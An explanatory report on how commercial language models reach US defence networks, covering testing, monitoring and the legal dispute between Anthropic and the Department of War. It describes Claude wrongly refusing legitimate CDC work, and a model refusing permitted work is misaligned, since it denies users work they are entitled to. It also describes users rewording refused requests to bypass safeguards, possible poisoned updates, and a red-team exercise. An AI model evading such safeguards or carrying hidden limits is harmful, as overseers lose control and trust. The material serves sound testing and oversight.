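# Safeguards, simulation and red-team testing of AI models used in defence

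## How a commercial AI model reaches a defence network

Armed forces use general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, for office work, intelligence analysis and planning. These models learn from large amounts of text to answer or continue whatever a user types. Commercial companies train most of them and also sell them to civilian customers, so a defence ministry usually buys a product whose behaviour someone else has shaped. Safeguards are measures, technical or not, intended to prevent, detect or stop misuse or dangerous behaviour of a model. Misuse means use that breaks the law, the contract or the company's usage policy. Companies and governments check whether safeguards work through red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail and report the faults they find so that they can be fixed. Companies and governments also use fixed sets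 of scored tasks, and simulations in which a model acts over several steps in a staged environment.

The hardest question is how to show that, after a company has changed a model because someone misused it, the new version resists that misuse better and still does its job well. The answer depends largely on who tested which version, and where. Most of the public record concerns the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War. Its AI portal, GenAI.mil, shows in some detail how a company's model reaches military users.

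### From training to a government version

The vendor, the company that trains the model or supplies it to the government, usually does the first part alone. It trains the model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing. It then trains the model further on example answers and ratings of answer quality, which also teaches it to decline certain requests. The vendor runs its own tests for skill and dangerous behaviour, and uses the results to decide whether to release the model.

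Military customers often receive a variant of the public model. GenAI.mil offers Google's Gemini for Government, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil, and Grok for Government from Elon Musk's company xAI, which is supplied to the Department under the name Starshield AI. The differences from the public products are partly known. Gemini for Government checks its answers against stored Google search results, which should reduce invented facts, though BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members worry the search results could corrupt the answers. ChatGPT Mil has chat, files, projects and "custom GPTs", which are versions that users set up with standing instructions. According to Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, Grok for Government has "auto", "fast" and "expert" reasoning modes and reusable playbooks for recurring work.

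Each of these features changes either the text the model receives or how it processes a request. The same underlying model can therefore refuse a request in one product and fulfil it in another, so a vendor's test results for the public product do not carry over to the military one without further checking.

There is often a contractor between the vendor and the Department, such as a cloud company that runs the servers or a software firm that builds the model into its own product. Contractors can add filters, logs and access rules, or leave them out, so they also affect the behaviour the user sees.

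### Security authorization and the Impact Levels

Before software can run on a Department network, an official must grant it an authority to operate, a formal decision that its security risk is acceptable. This involves a lot of paperwork, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the Department was trying out AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, to automate parts of it.

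The Department ranks cloud hosting environments on a scale of Impact Levels, according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes Level 5 as the highest authorization for environments that store and process non-public, sensitive unclassified data. Such data is officially called controlled unclassified information, which law or policy keeps from general release. Levels 6 and 7 are for classified networks. All three models on GenAI.mil have cleared Level 5.

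That clearance concerns where the data sits and how the service handles it. Suppose a logistics officer asks a model to reconcile two supply reports, and the model invents a figure for the fuel in stock. If the reports and the answer never leave the authorized servers, the service has still met all its Level 5 obligations. The same holds if a user talks the model into a task that the vendor's usage policy forbids. The authorization is evidence that outsiders cannot easily read the exchange, but not of how often the model errs, what it refuses or how easily someone can manipulate it. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the list of approved tools after "months of security testing", but "security" here may well mean only the protection of data.

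Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, approved an instruction that adds conditions for software development and took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers of proprietary software may use only AI services with formal cybersecurity approval, and the vendor must guarantee by contract that it will not share government data and prompts or train outside models on them. Designated authorities must be able to audit and monitor the use. Code written by AI counts as unverified input, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* also describes a duty to record the models, versions and significant datasets that a project used. This record matters for later repairs because an investigator cannot rerun a case without knowing which version produced the fault.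 The instruction governs only software projects, so it does not cover an officer who asks a chatbot to summarize a policy paper.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gives users access to the authorized models. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, but in 2025 the Department moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Some analysts feared that the move would sideline AI work, but Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had let the office work faster. The Department's AI strategy of January 2026 assigned the office seven projects, including GenAI.mil.

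The portal opened in December 2025 with Gemini, for a workforce of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials promised Claude, ChatGPT and Grok as well. A dispute over contractual limits on use kept out Claude, Anthropic's model, and the other two arrived on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT took more than six months to go from announcement to access. The Department announced its partnership with OpenAI in February (Executive Gov, *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*), and in mid-June OpenAI was planning a July start. Vendors release new models every few months, so military users can easily be working with an older version than the public has.

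Officials have given conflicting figures for the number of GenAI.mil users. On 22 September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the Department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. A day later Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, spoke of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, also gives the higher figure. A weekly count cannot exceed the count of everyone who has ever logged in, so one of the figures is wrong or out of date. Edwards reported that Stanley had already cited 1.7 million around the end of June, which suggests that Mazol was repeating an old total. Both officials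 said that roughly 80,000 people in the Department used generative AI before the portal, so use has grown steeply by either count.

Users also configure the models. By April 2026 they had built about 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, each combining a model with specific instructions and often specific files. In practice, the unit that uses a model is the last to configure it, and the vendor and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office probably could not have tested every agent.

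Classified work follows a separate track. According to *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Department announced agreements on 1 May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to bring their products into its Level 6 and 7 environments. The list includes companies that supply chips or cloud servers as well as companies that train models. Edwards later counted Oracle among the suppliers and said their products were already running on GenAI.mil at those levels. That second claim seems premature, because in the same article Stanley said the Department was still looking at higher classification levels, and in late September Mazol still described the move to the secret and top secret networks as a plan.

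Networks for classified work are often air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet or to the model's vendor. The vendor therefore cannot watch for misuse as it does with civilian customers, and it cannot send a correction remotely. Someone with the right clearance has to bring the new version in.

### Updates

Vendors often change their commercial models to add skills, cut costs or close a gap in the safeguards. The customer may also have reasons to change models. At the conference where Mazol gave his user figures, Stanley said that the Department lacks computing capacity and should choose models of the right size for each use. In some cases, that would presumably mean replacing a large model with a smaller one.

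Since June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has directed the Department and the intelligence agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The memorandum does not define a material modification. Retraining a model would surely count, and a stricter filter on incoming requests might. If it does, the rule would delay vendors who want to repair a model as well as stop them from quietly weakening one.

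Approving a model is not the same as testing it. The memorandum calls for testing of all AI systems in national security work, but leaves the methods to a later document, which the Department and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. That document is to be published only "where appropriate". The memorandum also orders agencies to speed up procurement so that the newest commercial models reach government users quickly. Each new model adds to the testing work, so testers will have less time for each one.

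### Four terms from military testing

Military testers use two pairs of terms. The logistics assistant can illustrate all four, and it is a realistic example because Executive Gov lists reconciling supply updates and drafting transport requirements among the uses of ChatGPT Mil.

Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification. If the specification requires every draft transport request to name each item, its quantity and the report it came from, the verifier looks for those entries. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need. A draft that passes verification may fail validation because the specification doesn't require the date by which the fuel must arrive. In developmental testing, engineers test the system under controlled conditions while they build or adapt it. For example, they might give the assistant a stored set of supply reports with planted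 contradictions and count how many it catches. In operational testing, typical users work with the system under realistic conditions. For example, a logistics staff might use the assistant through a night exercise with late and garbled reports, while evaluators count the errors that remain in the transport orders.

Developmental and operational tests can each serve verification or validation, but their results can differ considerably. An assistant that catches 95 of 100 planted contradictions in the laboratory may do harm at a headquarters where tired people have stopped checking its drafts.

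### Directive 3000.09 and the chatbot

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets demanding public rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both must go through rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, stays within the time and area its commander intended, and is robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences. Testers must also analyse unanticipated behaviour.

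The rule also requires appropriate verification, validation and testing of any change made after initial operational testing, to make sure that the change has not degraded critical safety features. A new operating state may need its own tests, and some changes may require a new operational test of the whole system. The Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards and approves the operational test plans of major programmes. Many autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, and a substantial change to the algorithms can trigger another review. The deputy secretary may waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

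The directive expressly excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and systems "that are not weapon systems". On any ordinary reading, that excludes a chatbot that drafts memos or summarizes reports. The Department's 2020 AI ethical principles, which the directive reproduces, are broader. They call for AI capabilities to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout the life of the system. A general assistant that 3 million people may ask about nearly anything fits that description poorly, because nobody has written down the uses to test.

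The directive's scope becomes unclear when a model helps to find targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or rank them, so the directive would cover a language model built into such a weapon. If the same model ranks the same targets in a separate analysis program, coverage depends on whether that program is part of a weapon system, a term the directive leaves to the Department's general dictionary to define.

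In *Defining Autonomy*, written for CSIS, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose widening the definition of an autonomous weapon system. They argue that the decision to strike increasingly lies in the software that merges sensor data and assigns targets, and that such software should count as an autonomous weapon system when it can select and engage targets without an operator. Their definition would still exclude an assistant that summarizes intelligence for an officer who then picks the target. But elsewhere in the paper they would include any software agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which could cover the assistant too. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours the smaller step of tightening definitions within the existing framework, arguing that people routinely confuse the present categories.

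The White House memorandum created an opportunity to adopt both proposals. It gave the Department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. No revised text appears to have come out by early October, although the Department may have finished one without publishing it. The last public revision dates from January 2023, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also lists it as the most recent.

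## What counts as misuse, and what counts as a safeguard

Directive 3000.09 does not cover most chatbots, so what military users may ask a chatbot to do depends on the law, the contract and the vendor's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. These rules often differ, so a request can be legal and still break the policy. A report of "misuse" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which rule the user broke.

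Misuse is also easy to confuse with intrusion, model error and wrongful refusal. An analyst who is authorized to use a model misuses it by having it compile a profile of a former spouse, which breaks the law. An intruder has no right to use the system, but may steal a password or, without logging in, hide instructions in a document that the model will later read. A model error can occur without any wrongdoing, as when the logistics officer in the earlier example asks a fair question and the model invents a fuel figure. In a wrongful refusal, the model turns down a request that its user had a right to make.

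These failures need different fixes, and fixing one can make another worse. Stronger passwords keep out intruders but do not stop the analyst. A vendor that trains its model to refuse more requests will probably reduce misuse, but it will also cause more wrongful refusals.

Officials may want strict safeguards against outsiders but no limits on their own use. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said that AI companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). A few months earlier, he had negotiated to remove Anthropic's limits on the Department's use of Claude. The two positions are compatible if the system can distinguish authorized users from outsiders.

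### Hard cases

Suppose an officer asks a language model to choose which of several vehicles an autonomous weapon should attack, and nobody will confirm the choice. The weapon has passed every review that the directive requires, and the request is lawful. But Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided a lawsuit between the company and the Department. If the contract incorporates that policy, the officer breaks the contract and the policy but not the law. If the contract allows all lawful uses, the officer breaks neither, and the model would be wrong to refuse. A tester who counts refusals therefore has to know which contract applies to tell whether a refusal is a success or a failure.

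Cyber operations raise a similar problem. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Department's suppliers had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. A request for help breaking into a foreign server could be ordinary work for a military operator, but it would break the usage policy and probably the law if it came from a civilian customer. The model receives the same text from both, and can respond differently only if the system supplies reliable information about who is asking.

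Some harmful results involve no misuse. An analyst might ask a model with search tools for a foreign suspect's contacts, and the model might also gather records about Americans the analyst never asked about. Anthropic raised this possibility with the Department when it objected to domestic surveillance. The model made the error, but the analyst's agency now holds data it may have no right to keep. A safeguard that checks only for bad intentions would miss this kind of error.

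Wrongful refusals can also make legitimate use look like misuse. If the model refuses an officer's legitimate question, the officer may reword it as fiction, or claim to be someone else, until the model answers. In the logs this looks like an attack on the model. An investigator who does not know what the officer was entitled to ask could easily tighten the safeguard that caused the wrongful refusal.

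### The refusals at the CDC

The refusals that mattered most in the lawsuit happened at a US civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the CDC was using the general commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security customers. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. A likely reason is that questions about dangerous germs are routine at the CDC but alarming from an unknown member of the public. The refusals were wrongful because the agency's mission required the work, although the model was probably behaving as Anthropic intended with strangers.

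Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. The company told the court that it had acted promptly, but an email from its contract talks with the Department, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, described the problem only as "almost resolved". The California court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was dissatisfied with the outcome. Its ruling does not include the number of prompts the model refused before and after the repair, so outsiders cannot judge how complete the repair was, or whether it also made the model easier to misuse.

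Even an accurate safeguard can produce many wrongful refusals, because legitimate requests vastly outnumber forbidden ones. Suppose users send a million requests a day, 100 of which are forbidden, and a filter blocks 95% of the forbidden requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. The filter stops 95 forbidden requests and lets 5 through. It also blocks 9,999 legitimate requests, which make up more than 99% of everything it blocks. A vendor that reported only the 95% figure would be accurate but would omit these wrongful refusals.

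### What each safeguard can stop

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, real-time safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Vendors and governments can add contract terms, and some vendors send their own staff to work alongside the users.

A trained refusal is part of the model, so it works on an air-gapped network without the vendor's help. It can stop a plain request for something forbidden, whether the request comes from an authorized user or an intruder. But because the model can judge only from its input, a user with a false but plausible story may get an answer. Trained refusals are among the easiest safeguards to test. Testers give the model forbidden and permitted requests, then count how many of the forbidden ones it answers and how many of the permitted ones it refuses. Before deploying a new Claude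 model, for instance, the Department and its cloud providers try prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the model's behaviour with baselines from models and people.

A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and flags or blocks forbidden ones. It can catch a request that the main model would have answered, and engineers can replace it without retraining the main model. Testers can measure its misses and false alarms with the same set of requests. It is much harder to show that a classifier upholds a rule about how people use an answer, because a ranked list of coordinates looks the same whether an officer will check it or a weapon will act on it.

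Monitoring records activity so that someone can review it later. It doesn't stop misuse by itself, but it may deter authorized users from it and help investigators find a stolen account. Claude Gov has a limited form of monitoring that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene. Anthropic has no access to the scores, so they are useful only if someone in the government reads them. An agency could test both the software and its own staff by planting requests that deserve a high score and seeing whether anyone responds.

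A usage policy works only if people read and follow it, so it can stop a conscientious officer but not someone who ignores it, such as an intruder. The policy does not change the model, so experiments on the model cannot measure the policy's effect. An auditor would have to examine what users did. Anthropic could not do this itself in the Department's case because it could not directly see how the Department used Claude.

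Contract terms set consequences for a breach, such as loss of the service. They probably restrain institutions better than individuals, and they depend on someone discovering the breach. Discovery is harder when a contractor stands between the vendor and the user, as when the Department got Claude through partner companies. Lawyers can test the wording on hypothetical cases in advance, but only an audit, a leak or a lawsuit will show whether the customer complies.

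Vendor staff on site may notice things that software misses, such as a unit connecting a model to a system without telling them. They cannot watch everyone on a network as large as GenAI.mil, where users also build their own agents. An exercise with staged misuse would show how much of it they catch. Neither the Department nor a vendor appears to have published one.

### OpenAI's design and Anthropic's

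On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Department of War's classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. OpenAI says it will enforce them through several layers. The models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of filters and other technical safeguards that OpenAI operates. OpenAI keeps full discretion over this stack and can run and update its classifiers. Engineers with security clearances will help the government, and cleared safety researchers will stay "in the loop".

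The contract language OpenAI published is narrower than the red lines. It allows the Department to use the system for all lawful purposes, but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, and from taking over other high-stakes decisions that the same authorities require a person to approve. If no rule requires human control, the published clause forbids nothing. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. However, the published clause on human control gives no date. The text gives the date of Directive 3000.09 only in a separate sentence about testing.

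OpenAI's main answer on autonomous weapons is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. This is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for server software that assigns targets to weapons in the field. Bondar and Mande, in the CSIS paper described earlier, say the decision to strike increasingly lies with such software.

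OpenAI and the Department strengthened the wording on surveillance within days. The original text barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of private information. An amendment of 2 March closed that gap by barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The amendment still covers only intentional acts, so it would not apply if an analyst's model gathered more about Americans than anyone requested.

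Anthropic's design relied much more on the contract. Claude Gov kept some of the commercial model's protections, but its monitoring could not block anything, and the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous warfare were not technically enforced. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the two uses had never been part of the company's contracts with the Department, and called their exclusion "our two requested safeguards" (Amodei, 2026).

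These facts are relevant to OpenAI's claim that other AI labs had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied primarily on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI doesn't name a company in that claim, but it also says that its own agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's. Anthropic's own evidence largely supports the claim for the two disputed uses. The support is weaker for the part about removed guardrails, because Claude Gov still had some of the commercial version's protections and Anthropic had built it for users with broader permissions.

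More layers of safeguards do not necessarily give more protection, and nobody has published a test of OpenAI's safeguards on a classified network. In a staff memo that The Information published, Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". His opinion is also weak evidence, because he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost the Department's business.

### The dispute over lawful uses

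In the autumn of 2025 the Department and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department asked the company to replace its usage restrictions with a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those limits too. Otherwise, he said, the Department would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March the Department formally designated it a supply chain risk under two separate statutes.

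The Department argues first that a company that forbids a lawful use puts its own judgment above that of the people with the authority to decide. Elected leaders and their commanders answer for how the country fights, while Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

It then argues that a limit that looks modest during negotiations could deny commanders a function during an operation, when they have no time to find another supplier. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Department to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. If his account is accurate, this is the Department's best evidence, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a vendor's permission.

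Finally, the Department argues that a vendor could secretly train its moral and policy judgments into a new version of the model, and that inspecting the model could not rule out such hidden limits. Two of the three appeals judges who heard the case in May took this concern seriously, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Gregory Katsas worried that the model would remain unpredictable, and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues more moderately that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

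The argument for excluding Anthropic is weakest when it turns from the contract to military operations. Anthropic's usage policy could not disable any system, and the government dropped its claim that the company could interfere with a model already in service. Training could make a model refuse an officer's request during an operation, but the refusals at the CDC came from a different version of Claude. All large language models are opaque, so opacity is not a reason to exclude Anthropic in particular.

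Anthropic made a separate argument for each limit. On weapons, Amodei wrote that partly autonomous weapons are vital to the defence of democracies and that fully autonomous ones may prove vital too. He objected that present models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. The company based this view on its own training and testing of Claude. It offered to work with the Department on reliability, but Amodei says the Department did not accept.

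This argument would no longer hold if a model became reliable enough. The Department could also reply that its weapons directive already requires realistic testing, which an unreliable model would fail even without a usage policy. That reply assumes the tests would expose the faults. The vendor may know of failures that the Department's testers would not think to look for, and the Department can waive its senior review of a weapon.

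Amodei objected to mass surveillance on the basis of rights. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. In his view, some mass surveillance remains legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, so a promise to follow the law is not a sufficient safeguard.

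Testing a model could not answer this second argument, because better models would make such surveillance more effective. An obvious objection is that a legislature, not a company, should repair gaps in the law. OpenAI also said that the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. But OpenAI then negotiated an amendment that expressly covers data bought from commercial sellers, which suggests that Amodei had found a real gap in the wording.

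The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggested. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, as saying in March that the Department could stop using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command. The courts therefore had to decide whether the government could go further and exclude the company from defence work.

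### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The statute at issue, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert the system. She read it as addressing covert acts, and held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

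She also examined the Department's evidence, mainly a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a declaration of 17 March, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. Lin noted that the Department tests each new model and decides when to deploy it, and that nobody had shown why those tests would miss such tampering.

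Neither incident the government cited persuaded her. She attributed the CDC's trouble to its use of the commercial model. In the other, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but the government did not show whether the executive doubted the model's ability or the operation's legality. Amodei had also told the Department before the exclusion that the company had no objection.

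The government's own conduct made Lin doubt that it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the model, and on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to the company that a deal was "very close". Lin concluded that the Department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a fair chance to respond, and skipped steps the statute requires. The government won on one constitutional claim about the president's powers, and on claims against agencies that had taken no final action. The ruling leaves the Department free to buy from another supplier.

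### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The Department had also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), and Anthropic challenged that decision in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September 2026 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Katsas.

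The case depended largely on a difference in wording between the two statutes. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage, "otherwise manipulate" or extract data from a product, and the majority held that this requires no malice. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive. They asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved unclear points in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

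Under that standard, Claude's refusals at one agency counted against Anthropic. The majority reasoned that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation under its terms of use, and that a similar refusal in combat could cost lives. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, objects that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The court also relied on the company's power to influence Claude through training and, in theory, through updates. The refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov because they came from the commercial product, but they show that safeguards designed for the public can block legitimate government work until someone fixes them.

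The judges also disagreed with Lin about the government's motive. They found no causal link between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion, and attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The wording of the two statutes can explain the courts' difference over malice, but not their difference over motive, because both courts were judging the same events.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. By Steptoe's account, she read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, and so would have found the exclusion unlawful. FASCSA's text gives her some support, because its list of risks includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and "otherwise manipulate" can be read as covering more acts of that kind. The majority could answer that Congress wrote "any person" in FASCSA but "adversary" in section 3252.

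The majority's reading could affect every vendor that builds safeguards into a model for the Department. A law firm writes on Mondaq that ordinary training, guardrails and contractual restrictions may now count as manipulation if they risk denying the government a function. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the Department could also use the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. OpenAI's classifiers, which the company says it can update at its own discretion, seem to fit that description better than Anthropic's unenforceable policy did, yet the Department accepted them. This supports the majority's view that the dispute was about a contract term, but it undercuts the claim that technical control by a vendor was the danger.

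On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's injunction against the designation under section 3252 remains in force, but it does not lift the exclusion under FASCSA. In October, Steptoe said the Department had not yet posted the formal order in the government's contracting database, which it must do before the exclusion can apply broadly to contractors.

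## Red-team testing and what it can show

Red-team testing is the usual way to find out how well a model's safeguards hold up when someone works hard to get past them. Testers follow rules agreed in advance and report the weaknesses they find so that they can be repaired. The two courts that judged Anthropic's exclusion compared statutes and motives, and neither had to decide how well the safeguards hold up.

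Definitions of red-teaming differ on who does the testing. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines it as a third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. DefenseScoop describes it as testing systems "internally" with an adversary's techniques. Both practices exist, so anyone told that a model has been red-teamed should ask whether the testers worked for the company that sells it.

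A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same tasks, which makes versions easy to compare, but a benchmark misses any weakness that nobody wrote a task for. Red-team testers choose each attempt based on the model's last answer, so they can follow up on anything odd. However, two teams never make quite the same attempts, which makes their results harder to compare.

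The term "red team" is confusing because security specialists also use it for people who attack networks. In a penetration test, testers try to break into a network or computer, and they succeed if they read a file or control a machine that should be closed to them. Someone testing a model may log in with a valid account, without breaking into anything. They succeed if the model gives an answer it should have withheld or takes an action it should not have taken.

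An auditor compares records and conduct with a standard. For a language model, an auditor could check whether the vendor ran the tests it promised and fixed the faults it found, which does not require prompting the model.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a headquarters wants to give its intelligence analysts an AI assistant that searches government and commercial databases. The law forbids the analysts from compiling profiles of Americans without authority, and the commander wants to know whether the assistant would compile them anyway.

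The testers begin with a threat model, which describes the identity, goals, skills and resources of the attacker they will imitate. Here the attacker might be an analyst with a valid login, a private grudge, no special technical skill and a few free evenings. A foreign intelligence service with a stolen password and several months would need a separate threat model, because an assistant that withstands the analyst may still fail against the service.

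The headquarters then decides how much access the testers get. It could give them only the chat window that analysts see, let them switch off the model's filters to learn how much the assistant depends on those filters, or let them examine the model's internal workings. Testers with more access usually find more faults in less time, but the attacker in the threat model would be unable to exploit some of those faults.

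The choice of testers affects which faults a red team finds. Working analysts know which questions would tempt a colleague and which databases hold the answers. Specialists in language models know how these models tend to fail. A lawyer may have to say which searches are unauthorized. A large crowd of amateurs will probably try a wider range of things than a few experts, but less persistently.

The rules set the working hours, the limits and the conditions for stopping. In this exercise the testers should not look up real people, so the headquarters adds records of invented Americans to a copy of the databases. The headquarters must also decide who may keep the transcripts and whether to warn the staff who monitor the system. If it doesn't warn them, the exercise tests the staff as well as the model.

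The testers record every prompt and answer, along with the exact model version and settings. They also record failed attempts, which are needed to calculate how often attempts succeed. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the assistant may refuse a request once and fulfil the same request later. Spring and Bawa point out that this deliberate variation often makes multiple trials necessary, though they add that ordinary software can be unpredictable too.

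Testers need to write a grading rule before they start. This means deciding, for example, whether the assistant fails if it gives one invented person's home address or only if it assembles a full profile. Preferably, people who did not make the attempts should grade them, since testers may be too ready to count their own attempts as successes. The test should also include requests that the analysts are entitled to make, because otherwise an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect result.

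The graders then rate the severity of each finding by how much harm it could do, how easily someone could repeat it, and how many users could try. A full profile that any analyst can get with one plain request is more urgent than a partial address that took an expert six hours to get.

The testers' report must let the vendor reproduce each failure, so it includes the prompts, the model version and the number of attempts. These details also make the report dangerous, so only those who need it for the repair should receive the full text. The repair might not involve changing the model. For example, if analysts don't need a commercial database of Americans' movements, the headquarters can disconnect it. After any repair, the testers rerun the old attempts and try new ones.

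### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that produced the forbidden result. If 5 of 500 attempts succeed, the rate is 1%. To interpret that figure, a reader has to know how many tries a real attacker would get and what the grader counted as a success.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which grows quickly with *k*:

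| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who can try a hundred times will probably get past a model that resists 99% of attempts to bypass its safeguards. Limits on the number of requests, or an alarm after repeated refusals, can protect the system without any change to the model.

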